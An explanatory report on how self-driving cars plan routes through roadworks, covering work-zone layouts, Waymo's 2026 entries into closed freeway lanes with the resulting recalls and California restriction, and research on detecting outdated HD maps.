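# How self-driving cars handle changed roads, and why they fail

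## How a self-driving car decides where to drive, and what roadworks change

A self-driving car is a road vehicle with an automated driving system (ADS), hardware and software that do all the driving within set conditions without anyone having to watch the road. The best-known examples are robotaxis, which carry paying passengers without a driver. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs robotaxis in several US cities, had passed 200 million fully autonomous miles by August 2026, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

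An automated driving system (ADS) chooses a path using live sensor measurements and knowledge its developers supplied beforehand, through a stored map or training. These normally agree, but at roadworks they conflict. A crew can close a lane with cones in minutes, leaving the asphalt, painted lines and stored map unchanged. Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes in 2026, which led California to bar the company's driverless cars from freeways that November.

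### From sensors to steering

In the classical design, the driving software is a chain of modules, each using the output of the one before. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) divides the chain into sensing, localisation against a map, perception, prediction, planning and control.

Waymo's cars collect raw measurements with three main types of sensor. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to build a three-dimensional picture of the surfaces around the car. Cameras record colour and text, such as the state of a traffic light or the wording of a sign. Waymo's Jaguar I-PACE carries 29 of them. Radar measures distance and speed, and keeps working in rain, fog and snow. For a traffic cone, lidar is good at measuring position and height, while the cameras record the cone's orange colour and the message on the sign beside it.

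Localisation means working out where the car is. Satellite positioning fails in tunnels and between tall buildings, so Waymo matches live sensor data against a high-definition (HD) map. This is a centimetre-scale map of lanes, signs, signals and the rules that go with them. According to Waymo (2020), staff first drive sensor-equipped cars down every street to collect lidar data. The company then turns the data into a map with speed limits, lane lines and signal positions, and tests it before sending it to the fleet.

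The HD map therefore gives the car landmarks for finding its position, and supplies the lane layout and the rules. Landmarks such as kerbs and buildings usually stay in place when cones block a lane, so the car can compute its position almost perfectly and still have the wrong record of which lanes are open. Waymo's engineers allow for this. The company now describes the map as a "prior", a starting assumption that the software treats as one more input alongside the sensors. In 2020, Waymo said that its cars compared sensor data with the map, rerouted when the two disagreed, and shared the change with the rest of the fleet. The car stops using a lane stored in the map only when live evidence outweighs the map.

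Perception uses the measurements to detect and classify objects, mark out the drivable area, and estimate where other road users are and how fast they are moving. Prediction then forecasts their movements over the next several seconds. The planner uses all of this to choose the car's path and speed, known as its trajectory, and control converts the trajectory into commands for steering, throttle and brakes.

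When a line of thirteen cones closes a lane, this chain can process every cone correctly and still send the car between them. Perception might locate all thirteen, and prediction would correctly forecast that they will stay put. But a planner that received only this information would treat them as thirteen small obstacles and might find a path through the gaps. To keep the car out of the lane, some stage has to join the cones into a line and treat that line as the edge of a closed area, which the earlier measurements don't do.

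### What end-to-end learning merges

For many years, engineers wrote rules by hand for much of this interpretation. Nebot and Berrio Perez say the weakness of that approach is the "long tail" of rare road situations, which has no practical limit, so no team can write a rule for each one. End-to-end learning replaces the chain with a neural network that turns sensor data into steering and acceleration commands. Developers train the whole network at once, using errors in the final driving to adjust every layer.

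Developers commonly train the network in two phases. The network first learns to imitate human drivers from many recordings of their driving. This works well for common scenes but poorly for rare ones, because the recordings contain few examples and people behave inconsistently in them. The second phase is reinforcement learning, in which the software earns a numerical reward for safe and smooth outcomes, often in simulation. Developers can fill this phase with scenes that are rare in the recordings, among which Nebot and Berrio Perez include unusual construction layouts.

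Merging the steps removes one problem with modular systems. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that the perception module in such a system may be trained towards a detection score that has little to do with good planning. For example, the module could score perfectly on detecting the thirteen cones without telling the planner whether the lane is open. Joint training pushes the network to extract whatever information bears on the driving decision, but it also makes the reasons for that decision harder to inspect. After a modular system enters a closed lane, an engineer can check whether perception reported the cones and what the planner did with them. A single network from camera image to steering angle has no fixed intermediate outputs to check.

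Few working systems sit at either extreme, and the term "end-to-end" has become overloaded, according to the survey. Many systems called end-to-end keep some internal structure. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a hybrid. One component quickly fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects and other features. A slower one, a vision-language model (a network trained on images and text together), interprets unusual scenes. Both feed a decoder that predicts other road users' behaviour, produces map information and generates trajectories. Waymo trains these parts jointly but keeps explicit objects and road elements inside the system. A separate validation layer checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law.

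Waymo uses a vehicle on fire to illustrate the slower component. The lanes around it may be physically clear, but the right response is to turn round or take another route. A coned-off lane is a far more common example of the same kind of problem, because the lane can be empty even though the car isn't allowed to use it. The validation layer offers less protection here than it may seem to. Driving into an empty closed lane is physically possible and may not put the car on course for a collision, so the validation layer can reject the path only if some part of the system has already registered the closure.

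Companies disagree about how far to move towards a single network. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of end-to-end systems, and reports Waymo's view that pure versions do not meet its safety bar at its scale of operation. Waymo has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and its own post gives no comparative figures. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* finds the two companies' designs closer than their rivalry suggests. For roadworks, whether a system is called end-to-end matters less than whether it has been programmed or trained to interpret a temporary closure.

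### Who is responsible for the driving

Not every car that steers itself has an ADS. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering standards body SAE International, sets out the usual scale, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). The scale is based on the "dynamic driving task", which includes steering, braking, accelerating, watching the surroundings and responding to them from moment to moment, but not choosing the destination. Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most for roadworks.

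| Level | Who watches the road | Who acts when the system cannot go on |
|---|---|---|
| 2, partial driving automation | The driver, all the time | The driver |
| 3, conditional driving automation | The ADS | A person in the car, who must be ready to take over |
| 4, high driving automation | The ADS | The ADS |

Level 2 is driver assistance. The system steers and controls speed, and the person in the driver's seat supervises and stays responsible. An ADS begins at Level 3. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the international version of the SAE document, gives examples that show how Level 4 differs from Level 3. A Level 3 feature might handle heavy freeway traffic but leave the fallback to a person, whereas a Level 4 feature might drive within a bounded city centre and perform its own fallback.

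The level applies to the feature in use at the time, so one car can operate at different levels during a single trip. It also depends on the role the design assigns to people, whatever they actually do, so a driver who stops watching the road while Level 2 assistance is on is still the driver. This is true even of systems such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which Nebot and Berrio Perez class as "L2++" because it can carry out nearly the whole driving task on a city trip. If such a car heads for a row of cones, the driver is responsible for braking, whereas no passenger in a Level 4 robotaxi has that duty.

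The California DMV issues permits for self-driving cars, and its rules, *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, define the operational design domain of an automated driving system (ADS) as the set of operating conditions in which the system is specifically designed to function. These conditions can include weather, time of day, and the presence or absence of particular road features. A developer could therefore exclude freeway work zones from the domain, but this would help only if the car avoided every such zone or detected in time that it had reached one.

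When a trip cannot or should not continue, the system may bring the car to a minimal risk condition, which is "a stable, stopped condition". On a quiet street, the car may only need to pull over to the kerb. In a freeway lane next to a work zone, with the shoulder closed and traffic merging from behind, it may have trouble finding a safe place to stop.

### How a work zone is laid out

In the United States, the layout of roadworks follows the *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* (MUTCD), which the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) publishes. Part 6 of the 11th edition, *Temporary Traffic Control* (2023), defines a work zone as an area of highway with construction, maintenance or utility work. The zone runs from the first warning sign or flashing light on a vehicle to the END ROAD WORK sign or the last traffic-control device. FHWA divides a typical zone into four areas.

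Drivers learn what lies ahead from signs in the advance warning area. On freeways, FHWA recommends placing signs half a mile or more upstream, because drivers there expect uninterrupted flow. For a series of three signs, it places the nearest 1,000 feet before the start of the restriction, the middle one 1,500 feet before that, and the farthest another 2,640 feet back. Drivers therefore reach the first sign 5,140 feet before the restriction, or about 54 seconds at 65 mph.

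In the transition area, traffic moves out of its normal path, usually along a taper, a slanting line of cones or drums. The activity area comes next and contains the work space, the lane or lanes open to traffic, and often an empty buffer. In the termination area, drivers return to their normal path, sometimes with a short taper of 50 to 100 feet to show that the lane is available again.

The length of a taper depends on speed and on how far traffic must move sideways. For speeds of 45 mph or more the formula is

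L = W × S

where L is the length in feet, W the width of the sideways shift in feet and S the speed in mph. S may be the posted limit, the speed that 85 per cent of drivers stayed at or below before the work began, or the speed the planners anticipate. At 40 mph or less the formula becomes L = W × S² / 60, so a 12-foot lane on a 30 mph street needs only 180 feet.

To close a 12-foot lane on a 65 mph freeway, the taper should be at least 12 × 65 = 780 feet long, which a car at that speed covers in a little over eight seconds. FHWA advises that the gap between devices, in feet, should not exceed the speed limit in mph within the taper, or twice that figure along the straight line beyond it, which here means 65 feet and 130 feet. At 65-foot spacing, the taper has 12 gaps and 13 devices, each one foot further across the lane than the last. A state may ask for more cones. Washington State Legislature's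 *Tapers* (2011) set 40 feet in the taper and 80 feet beyond it for roads of 50 to 70 mph.

A car about 16 feet long and less than 7 feet wide fits easily through a 130-foot gap. If it continued straight in the closing lane, it would hit about half the cones in the taper, but they would hardly stop it, because FHWA requires cones to be made of material that a vehicle can strike without damage. Drums must also be light and deformable, and FHWA says they work because they "give the appearance of being formidable obstacles". The entrance to a closed freeway lane is deliberately soft so that a driver who makes a mistake hits plastic. Solid barriers protect the work space in some work zones, but FHWA advises against forming a merging taper from them except in low-speed urban areas.

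The closed lane beyond the taper may also look usable. Engineers may leave a buffer there, ahead of the work space, and FHWA says no work, vehicles or materials should occupy it. As a guide to the buffer's length, FHWA offers the stopping distance, which is 645 feet at 65 mph. The closed lane can therefore be bare asphalt between its original painted lines, with a cone every 130 feet down one side, for nearly seven seconds of driving at that speed. Drivers keep out because they know the cones mean the lane is closed.

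Roadworks do not always mark the changed route in a standard way. FHWA provides typical layouts but tells engineers to alter them to fit the site, and much of the spacing is guidance that is not binding. Some moving operations, where a crew works its way along the road, use no cones and rely on arrow boards or flashing lights on a truck. Crashes also cause temporary closures, and FHWA notes that it is difficult to make specific plans for these because incidents vary so much.

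### Which rule each change suspends

Each kind of temporary change switches off a rule that holds on the same stretch of road the rest of the time.

| Change | Normal rule that it suspends | What applies instead |
|---|---|---|
| Closed lane | A marked lane in the car's direction is open to traffic | Merge before the end of the taper and stay out until the closure ends |
| Shifted lane | Stay between the permanent painted lines | Follow the temporary path, even across old lines or onto the shoulder |
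| Closed ramp | A car may take any entrance or exit on its route | Continue to another ramp or follow the signed detour |
| Contraflow | Keep to the usual side of the road, and expect traffic in a lane to run one way | Use a lane that normally carries opposing traffic, sometimes by turns |
| Flagger | Signs, signals and ordinary right of way settle who goes first | Obey the person or the paddle |
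| Old paint left visible | Painted lines mark the lanes | Cones, temporary markings and signs override the paint |

A shifted lane and a closed lane can both begin with a slanting line of orange cones, called a taper. Traffic stays in a shifted lane and follows the bend, but it has to merge out of a closed one. FHWA sets the shifting taper at about half the length of a merging one, or 390 feet in the 65 mph example, but a car needs to know whether the lane shifts or closes before it has seen the whole taper. An arrow board, which is a panel of yellow lights, can show which it is, and the largest type must be legible from a mile away. FHWA permits arrow and chevron displays only for lane closures on roads with several lanes. For work on the shoulder, the board must show a caution pattern instead, so the pattern indicates whether the lane next to the board is open.

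A self-driving car often has to read text to detect that a ramp is closed. Portable message signs announce many of these closures, and the text may alternate between two screens of up to three lines each. Roads closed to through traffic but open to residents are even harder to handle, because the barricades usually leave a gap and a written sign explains who may use it.

A flagger's STOP paddle has the same red octagon as an ordinary stop sign but means something different. At a stop sign, a driver halts, then proceeds once the way is clear. At the paddle, the driver waits until it turns to SLOW, even if the road looks empty, because traffic from the other direction may be using the single open lane. FHWA requires a WAIT ON STOP sign with the remote-controlled version of the paddle, presumably because people also confuse the two rules.

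Old lane markings are the change most likely to make the car's sources of information conflict. FHWA's general advice is to remove or cover any marking or sign that contradicts the temporary path. For shorter jobs and moving operations, it accepts that permanent markings may stay visible if other devices emphasise the right path. A lane-detection module can then report the old lines accurately, and they will match the HD map, while only the cones show the temporary path. Removing markings can also leave scars, which WisDOT, Wisconsin's transport department, warns can be a challenge in its training material on automated vehicles. Caltrans (2026), its Californian counterpart, suggests that agencies wanting to accommodate driving automation consider continuous markings at the start of a work zone and through lane transitions, and closer spacing or wider reflective bands on the cones for night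 and bad weather.

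## Waymo's entries into closed freeway lanes in 2026

Waymo opened freeway trips to passengers in Los Angeles in November 2025, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Over the following year, its cars drove into closed parts of freeways at least 24 times. Thirteen entries happened in April and May 2026, before Waymo updated its software to prevent them, and eleven happened in October and November, after the update.

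The fullest record of the first thirteen entries is *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA regulates vehicle safety in the United States and publishes the defect reports that manufacturers send it. Waymo wrote this one, so it is the company's account of its own fault. Waymo uses the term "construction zone" for a work zone.

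### Phoenix, April 11 and 19

On April 11, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a freeway work zone. The same thing happened five more times on April 19. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the six events on April 20.

Waymo describes these work zones as "pre-planned", so someone had scheduled the closures. With that schedule, Waymo could in principle have kept its cars off the ramps without relying on their sensors, but the company doesn't state whether it had the schedule. The signs at the ramps should have been a second safeguard, but the software did not recognise them.

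The committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had introduced "operational mitigations", including better awareness of freeway closures and a better response to them. By mid-May, Waymo's cars were driving on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area.

### The Bay Area, May 18

On May 18, seven Waymo cars entered Bay Area freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said they drove "between cones designating lane closure in the adjacent lane". This suggests that the cars crossed the line of cones from an open lane, rather than continuing straight in a lane that was closing.

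Elliot Slade was a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, according to The Washington Times (2026). He and his fiancée were going home from San Mateo to San Francisco. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, he describes lanes merging, one lane disappearing and other cars "all over the place". He says that there were construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the Waymo sped up.

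According to Johns (2026), in *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*, the car was about five minutes into its journey along US 101 when it reached the work zone. It first moved to merge into other lanes, then drove through the cones and accelerated. A highway patrol car chased it, and Slade heard shouts of "Stop Waymo". The car eventually left the freeway and drove into a residential neighbourhood. Waymo later gave Slade three free rides, each worth up to $40.

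Slade's recollection suggests how the car could have entered the closed lane, though it cannot show what the software computed. The car had to merge in dense traffic, and the closed lane beside it was probably much emptier. If the planner treated that lane as open road, accelerating along it would have been normal driving. Slade described a lane running out, so his car may instead have been in the closing lane itself. The seven cars may not all have entered the same way.

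### The June recall

The Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving again on May 19, this time until Waymo had found and addressed the root causes. It had considered the May 18 entries "and other events", which Waymo does not describe, so the spring's total is at least thirteen. The pause stopped freeway rides in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix and Miami, according to MyNewsLA. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) reports that Waymo told Reuters it had "identified an area of improvement" around freeway work zones and had voluntarily restricted its operations.

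Waymo's Safety Board reviewed the problem on June 1 and asked for more information about how the cars performed around work zones. On June 8 it decided on a recall. Waymo reported the defect to the regulator, NHTSA, on June 12. NHTSA acknowledged the report on June 17 in *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), under the number 26E035.

In a software recall, the manufacturer declares a safety defect and fixes it by changing the code, so the cars don't have to be taken to a garage. Recall 26E035 covered 3,871 of Waymo's fifth-generation systems, the ones that could drive on freeways without a driver. Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect, as expected for a fault in shared software. Waymo owned every affected car, so it had no outside owners to notify.

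Waymo wrote that the cars could enter freeway work zones and drive through them at speed because the system was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", failed to recognise the work zone, or both. These faults occur at different stages of the driving software. In the first case, a car may detect the closure but still choose the closed lane because something else on the road appears more dangerous. In the second, it chooses a lane without having detected the closure.

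Waymo's first description of the remedy was vague. In the version of the filing that NHTSA dates June 17, Waymo promised software to help cars avoid work zones and detect when they were inside one, along with "additional operational protocols". The amended version of July 2 lists six changes.

| Change in the June remedy | When it can help | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Better recognition of freeway work zones | Before entry | The car's sensors and software registering the closure |
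| Higher priority for work zones over other freeway hazards | Before entry | The car having recognised the work zone |
| Lower speed | After a possible entry | The car detecting that it may be in a work zone |
| Better response to authorised emergency vehicles | After a possible entry | The car detecting that it may be in a work zone |
| Operational changes for pre-planned work zones | Before the car arrives, or as it approaches | Waymo knowing about the closure |
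| More remote assistance | After entry | The car or a person noticing the entry |

Much of this remedy depends on the car detecting the work zone. If it fails to detect one at all, giving work zones a higher priority has no effect, and nothing prompts the car to slow down or to respond differently to a police car behind it. The word "may" leaves room for Waymo to set the car to slow down on weaker evidence than it would need to rule out a lane. The operational changes are the main safeguard that can work without the car's perception, but they cover only planned closures that Waymo has heard about.

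Several changes correspond to events in the spring. The operational changes address the pre-planned closures in Phoenix, and the new response to emergency vehicles would apply to a chase like the one Slade describes. Waymo also wrote that its operational changes "enable more Remote Assistance capability" after a car enters a work zone, which implies that its remote staff could previously do less to help such a car.

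Waymo began updating the cars' software on June 16 and had updated every car capable of driverless operation by June 29. It began to resume freeway driving on June 25, presumably with cars that had already been updated.

Press reports give a later date for the return. MyNewsLA puts it in late July, and *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* (Barmann, 2026) puts the return to California and Arizona freeways in late July and early August. The filing and the press reports can both be right, because Waymo wrote in the filing that it "began to resume freeway operations", which could include test drives, trips by employees or service in a limited area. Most likely, some cars returned in June and ordinary passengers in California could take freeway trips again about a month later.

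### Eleven more entries in the autumn

The next known entries came about three months after the last car received the update. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites documents from a second recall, which list eight closed-lane incidents involving Waymo cars between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) also gives a total of eleven.

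One group of three cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, just north of San Mateo and on the same route that Slade had taken in May. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates these entries to November 5, but November 9 is more likely. Rivers dates exactly three of the events in the recall documents to November 9. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on Tuesday, November 17, places the Burlingame entries "last week", which fits Monday the 9th and rules out Thursday the 5th. If Potter's date were correct, the Burlingame cars would be among the earlier eight, and three other cars would have entered closed lanes on the 9th.

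The other incident that drew attention was on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, where the California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break, in which patrol cars drive in front of traffic to slow it or hold it back while a crew works further ahead. Officers were clearing debris from the northbound side near John Daly Boulevard, according to Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*. A driverless Waymo approached and tried to pass the patrol cars. An officer swerved to block it, and it eventually moved back into line.

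Reporters disagree about how aggressive the manoeuvre in the video was. Potter writes that the Waymo edged towards an opening and hesitated. Barmann describes it "blasting past" the patrol cars in the fast lane, and Rivers adds that it drove briefly onto the shoulder. Maxwell (2026) notes in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* that it switched on its turn signal at one point.

The date of the incident is also less certain than that of the Burlingame entries. Potter gives Friday, November 6. Maxwell, writing on November 11, gives Tuesday, November 10, but a television station shared the video that day, and she may have mistaken that date for the date of the incident. Rivers places the incident a day after the Burlingame entries, and KQED puts both in the same week, so November 10 has better support than November 6.

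In a traffic break, moving patrol cars close the road without cones, tapers or closure signs, and nobody can enter the closure on a map in advance. Waymo's June remedy included a better response to emergency vehicles, but only for a car that detects it may be in a work zone. By that wording, the change would not have applied on I-280 unless the software had mistaken the traffic break for a work zone. The I-280 incident therefore isn't clear evidence that the remedy failed, but the Burlingame entries are, because they involved the type of closure it was designed for.

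### California's restriction and Waymo's reply

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted Waymo's permits for commercial service and driverless testing on November 11, two days after the probable date of the Burlingame entries. The order barred driverless Waymo cars from every freeway in the state but let the company continue to carry passengers on surface streets. California regulations that took effect on July 1 allow the DMV to restrict a company's fleet size, service area, speeds or operating conditions, as Maxwell explains, so the department could restrict freeway driving alone.

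The DMV said it issued the order because Waymo's driverless freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". It cited repeated entries into active work zones where workers, vehicles and equipment were present. Its spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, told KQED that the latest incidents came after the "prior restrictions and corrective actions" that followed the May 18 entries. He said the traffic break had also contributed to the order.

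To have the restriction lifted, Waymo must show the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action. MyNewsLA reports that it must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain. If the DMV's review finds remaining deficiencies, the restriction will stay in place. The DMV has given no timetable, according to Potter.

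Waymo imposed the May pause itself and began to lift it on June 25, after judging its own repair sufficient. In California, the DMV now decides when the November restriction ends. The conditions are also broader than the June remedy, because they include emergency vehicles outside work zones. Waymo can still gather evidence on freeways, where it continues to test with trained specialists behind the wheel.

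Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets. Before the pause, it had allowed them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The DMV has no authority outside California, so the pause elsewhere was Waymo's own decision.

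Waymo replied that the encounters on US 101 had involved no injuries or collisions, that it had extended the pause to evaluate its performance, and that it was working with the DMV to resume freeway driving. In the statement as MyNewsLA quotes it, Waymo does not mention I-280. Waymo also called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter. That description is hard to reconcile with eleven entries in 40 days, although we can't fairly estimate how rare they were without knowing how many closures Waymo's cars passed correctly.

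None of the eleven entries led to a collision, but that is weak evidence that the risk is low. If each entry independently had the same probability p of a collision, the probability of eleven entries without one would be (1 − p)^11, which does not fall below 5 per cent until p reaches about 0.24. The record is therefore compatible with a collision in nearly one entry in four, as well as with a far lower rate. The outcome of an entry also depends partly on how far along the closed lane the crew is working. The DMV based its order on the hazard to workers, so it could act before a car hit one.

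### The November recall

Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA on November 19 and announced them the next day, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One of them, 26E086, concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo says its cars may, in unusual circumstances, enter such a lane and keep driving in it. The company again reported no collisions or injuries.

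The other recall concerns intersections where police or other emergency personnel direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions and then something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo finished updating the cars to address the problem on November 6, before it filed the recall.

Waymo had no final remedy for entries into closed freeway lanes when it filed, and Rivers reported on November 30 that the company was still working on one. In the meantime, Waymo is keeping driverless cars off freeways, which prevents further entries but also suspends its driverless freeway service.

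Rivers and Hale both put the size of the November recall, 26E086, at 4,488 vehicles. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that gives 3,871. That was the size of the June recall, so whoever wrote the report probably copied the older figure. The higher number also fits the November recall's wider scope, since it covers both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system and the June recall covered only the fifth.

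Waymo described the defect in its June recall as cars entering freeway work zones, and in its November recall as cars entering closed freeway lanes. The later wording covers more situations, because a lane can also close for a crash, debris or a police operation. It also combines two failures, entering a closed lane and not responding properly afterwards. A car that enters by mistake could still detect the error, slow down and leave or stop.

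### What the filings establish about the cause

NHTSA's form has a separate field for the cause of a defect, and Waymo left it blank in both the June and the July versions of the first filing. Its explanation is limited to a few phrases elsewhere in the document. For Phoenix, Waymo wrote that its cars did not recognise the ramp-closure signs. For the Bay Area, it wrote that its cars missed the work zone "and/or" detected it but gave it too little weight. It did not say which reason applied to which of the seven cars, so either could account for all seven.

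Better recognition of closed lanes would do little to fix the problem if a car had already identified the closed lane and entered it to avoid, for example, a merging truck. The truck is only an example because Waymo does not name the "other freeway hazards" that its cars were avoiding. Waymo also does not say whether the cars had detected the individual cones.

The role of stored information is also unclear, because Waymo does not mention its HD map in the filing. The events in both places could have happened with a map that still showed the ramps and lanes as open, or with an updated map that the planner overrode. For Phoenix, the word "pre-planned" leaves at least three possibilities: Waymo never received the closure schedule, received it but did not pass it to the cars, or passed it on in a form that did not change their routes.

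Waymo also says little about remote assistance. It does not explain whether any of the thirteen cars sent a request for help, whether staff noticed the entries as they happened, or what instructions staff could have sent to a car already travelling at speed between the cones and a work crew.

The June remedy did not prevent every entry in the autumn, even though all the cars had it. The entries alone do not show which part of the remedy fell short. The recognition software may have missed closures that looked different from those Waymo had prepared for, or the planner may still have ranked some other hazard above a recognised closure. Logs from the three Burlingame cars could distinguish between these explanations if they record whether the software had marked the lane as closed before each car crossed the cones.

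## When the stored map no longer matches the road

Waymo's filings don't make clear whether its HD map contributed to its cars entering closed lanes in 2026. It could have, because a stored map still shows the old road after a crew has closed or moved a lane.

### What the planner takes from the map

The planner takes each lane's shape, permitted movements and speed limit from the HD map. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (Schwarzkopf, Immel and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually complete public example covering 60 square kilometres of German cities. The map has 29 classes of road feature and 120 classes of traffic sign, and links every sign and traffic light to the lanes it governs. Annotators spent about 10,000 working hours on it, or roughly 160 hours per square kilometre.

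With a map like this, a car can plan for road that its sensors cannot see yet. The map can also keep the car on what *Trust, but Verify* (Lambert and Hays, 2021) calls legal "rails". The paper warns that software which treats the map as certain may make confident but wrong assumptions once the road has changed.

Suppose a crew shifts a 12-foot lane six feet to the left. The stored centre line now runs along the right-hand edge of the temporary lane, where the cones stand. A planner that scores paths partly by their distance from the stored centre line will penalise the correct path and favour one that hits the cones. The stored speed limit may also be too high for the work zone, and the stored route may lead to a closed ramp. *WZPlanner* (2026), which presents a path planner for work zones, notes that they often combine shifted lanes, a shoulder used as a lane and a detour missing from the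 map.

*NavMapFusion* (2025) tested a neural network that draws the lanes around a car from live sensor data and an ordinary navigation map. The network sometimes relied too heavily on the map, leaving out parts of the road that the sensors detected but the map lacked. When the researchers deleted more than 70 per cent of the map's lines, the network did worse than it did with no map. Deleting 10 per cent of the lines at random during training made it more robust, because it could not rely on the map being complete.

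### How software detects that the map is wrong

Map change detection begins with the car's estimated position. The software takes the surrounding part of the map and draws it from the camera's viewpoint, so that each stored lane line falls where it should appear in the camera image. Lambert and Hays also use lidar to remove map lines that lie behind a truck or a building, since the camera would not see those lines even if the map were correct. Alternatively, they project the camera images onto the ground and compare them with the map from above.

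This step needs an accurate position. If the car's heading is off by one degree, a line 50 metres ahead appears almost 0.9 metres out of place, which can look like a shifted lane. Outdated map elements can in turn make the position less accurate. *RTMap* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that the average sideways error fell from 16 to 12.5 centimetres when its software stopped using elements it had classed as outdated.

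The software then compares the drawn map with the image. Older systems first detected objects and then matched them to the map, but *Diff-Net* (2021) points out that an early false detection can make every later step wrong. Diff-Net instead compares features of the two pictures within a single network. Lambert and Hays's model reached 72 per cent accuracy on real changes when it took the map and camera image as stacked layers of one input, but did no better than guessing when it processed the two separately and combined them late.

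The network outputs a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the score counts as a change. A lower threshold catches more changes but raises more false alarms. The first car to reach a new closure has only its own sensor data, but a mapping company can wait for several cars to pass before it decides whether the road has changed. *High Definition Map Mapping and Update* (2024), a survey, describes systems that combine data from several passes into a confidence value.

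After detecting a change, the car can discard the affected part of the map and drive by what its sensors detect, or choose another route. Repairing the map is harder because the software also has to work out what replaced the old layout. Du and colleagues sort map elements into those that still match, those that are outdated and those that are new. *SceneEdited* (2025) describes two ways to repair the map. A system can first mark where the changes are, or it can produce a new map directly from the old map and current images. An operator can then send the corrected map to the rest of its fleet.

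### How well change detection works

Lambert and Hays built the first public dataset of real map changes, from more than nine months of driving by a self-driving fleet. It has 1,043 recordings, averaging 54 seconds, from six US cities, and more than 200 of them contain a real change. Those were too few to train on, so the researchers inserted six types of artificial change, such as a deleted crossing or an added bike lane, into correct maps. They kept the real changes for testing.

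Lambert and Hays's best models for detecting map changes were about 84 per cent accurate on artificial changes and 72 to 73 per cent accurate on real ones, where guessing would give 50. The model that was most accurate on real changes caught 72 per cent of the changed frames and correctly identified 74 per cent of the unchanged ones. Lambert and Hays concluded that such models were still far from accurate enough to use in a vehicle.

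The dataset covers permanent changes to lanes and crossings. Lambert and Hays deliberately left out temporary closures marked by cones or barriers, and proposed that the car's object detection handle them. A system could therefore do well on this dataset and still drive into a coned-off lane.

Later results on the same data are still modest. Du and colleagues tested their system on added and removed crossings. It identified 48.9 per cent of the changed cases and 66 per cent of the unchanged ones, a mean of 57.4 per cent. The method from *Trust, but Verify* averaged 54.1 per cent on the same test. Both averages are well below 72 per cent, presumably in part because the test covered only crossings.

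The original dataset could not be used to test map repairs because it records whether the old map fits the road but does not include the correct new map (*Mind the map!*, 2023). In *ArgoTweak*, Wild, Valencia and Jensfelt (2025) added the missing maps for real changes and edited other maps by hand to create realistic changes for training. A model trained on changes generated by fixed rules lost 36 percentage points of accuracy when tested on real changes, while the same model trained on the hand-made changes lost only 3.5.

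Wild and colleagues also scored how well the model drew the updated map, using mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a model draws the right elements close to their true positions. The model scored 78.5 on unchanged elements and 14.0 on changed ones, which is the relevant score for a car approaching a work zone. On newly inserted elements, it scored only 7.6. Its overall score was still 78.8, because most of any map is unchanged and the model can do well by copying the stored map.

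### Why most alarms can be false

Changes are rare, so even an accurate detector is hard to use. Lambert and Hays divided the six cities into 30-metre squares and counted how many had a lane or crossing change within five months. The rate ranged from 0.7 per 1,000 squares in Palo Alto to about 7 per 1,000 in Pittsburgh. At any moment, a car had about a 1 in 18,000 chance of meeting a changed square. These figures exclude freeways and most roadworks, so the rate for all changes must be higher.

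Suppose that 1 stretch of road in 1,000 has changed, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of changes and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of unchanged stretches. Out of 100,000 stretches, 100 have changed and the detector catches 95 of them. It also raises 999 false alarms on the other 99,900. The share of alarms that are real is

95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 8.7%

A second cue of the same quality would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first cue's errors. If the car acts only when both cues raise an alarm, about 90 real changes and 10 false alarms remain, so about 90 per cent of the alarms are real. However, the car now misses about 10 of the 100 changes, compared with 5 when it uses a single cue.

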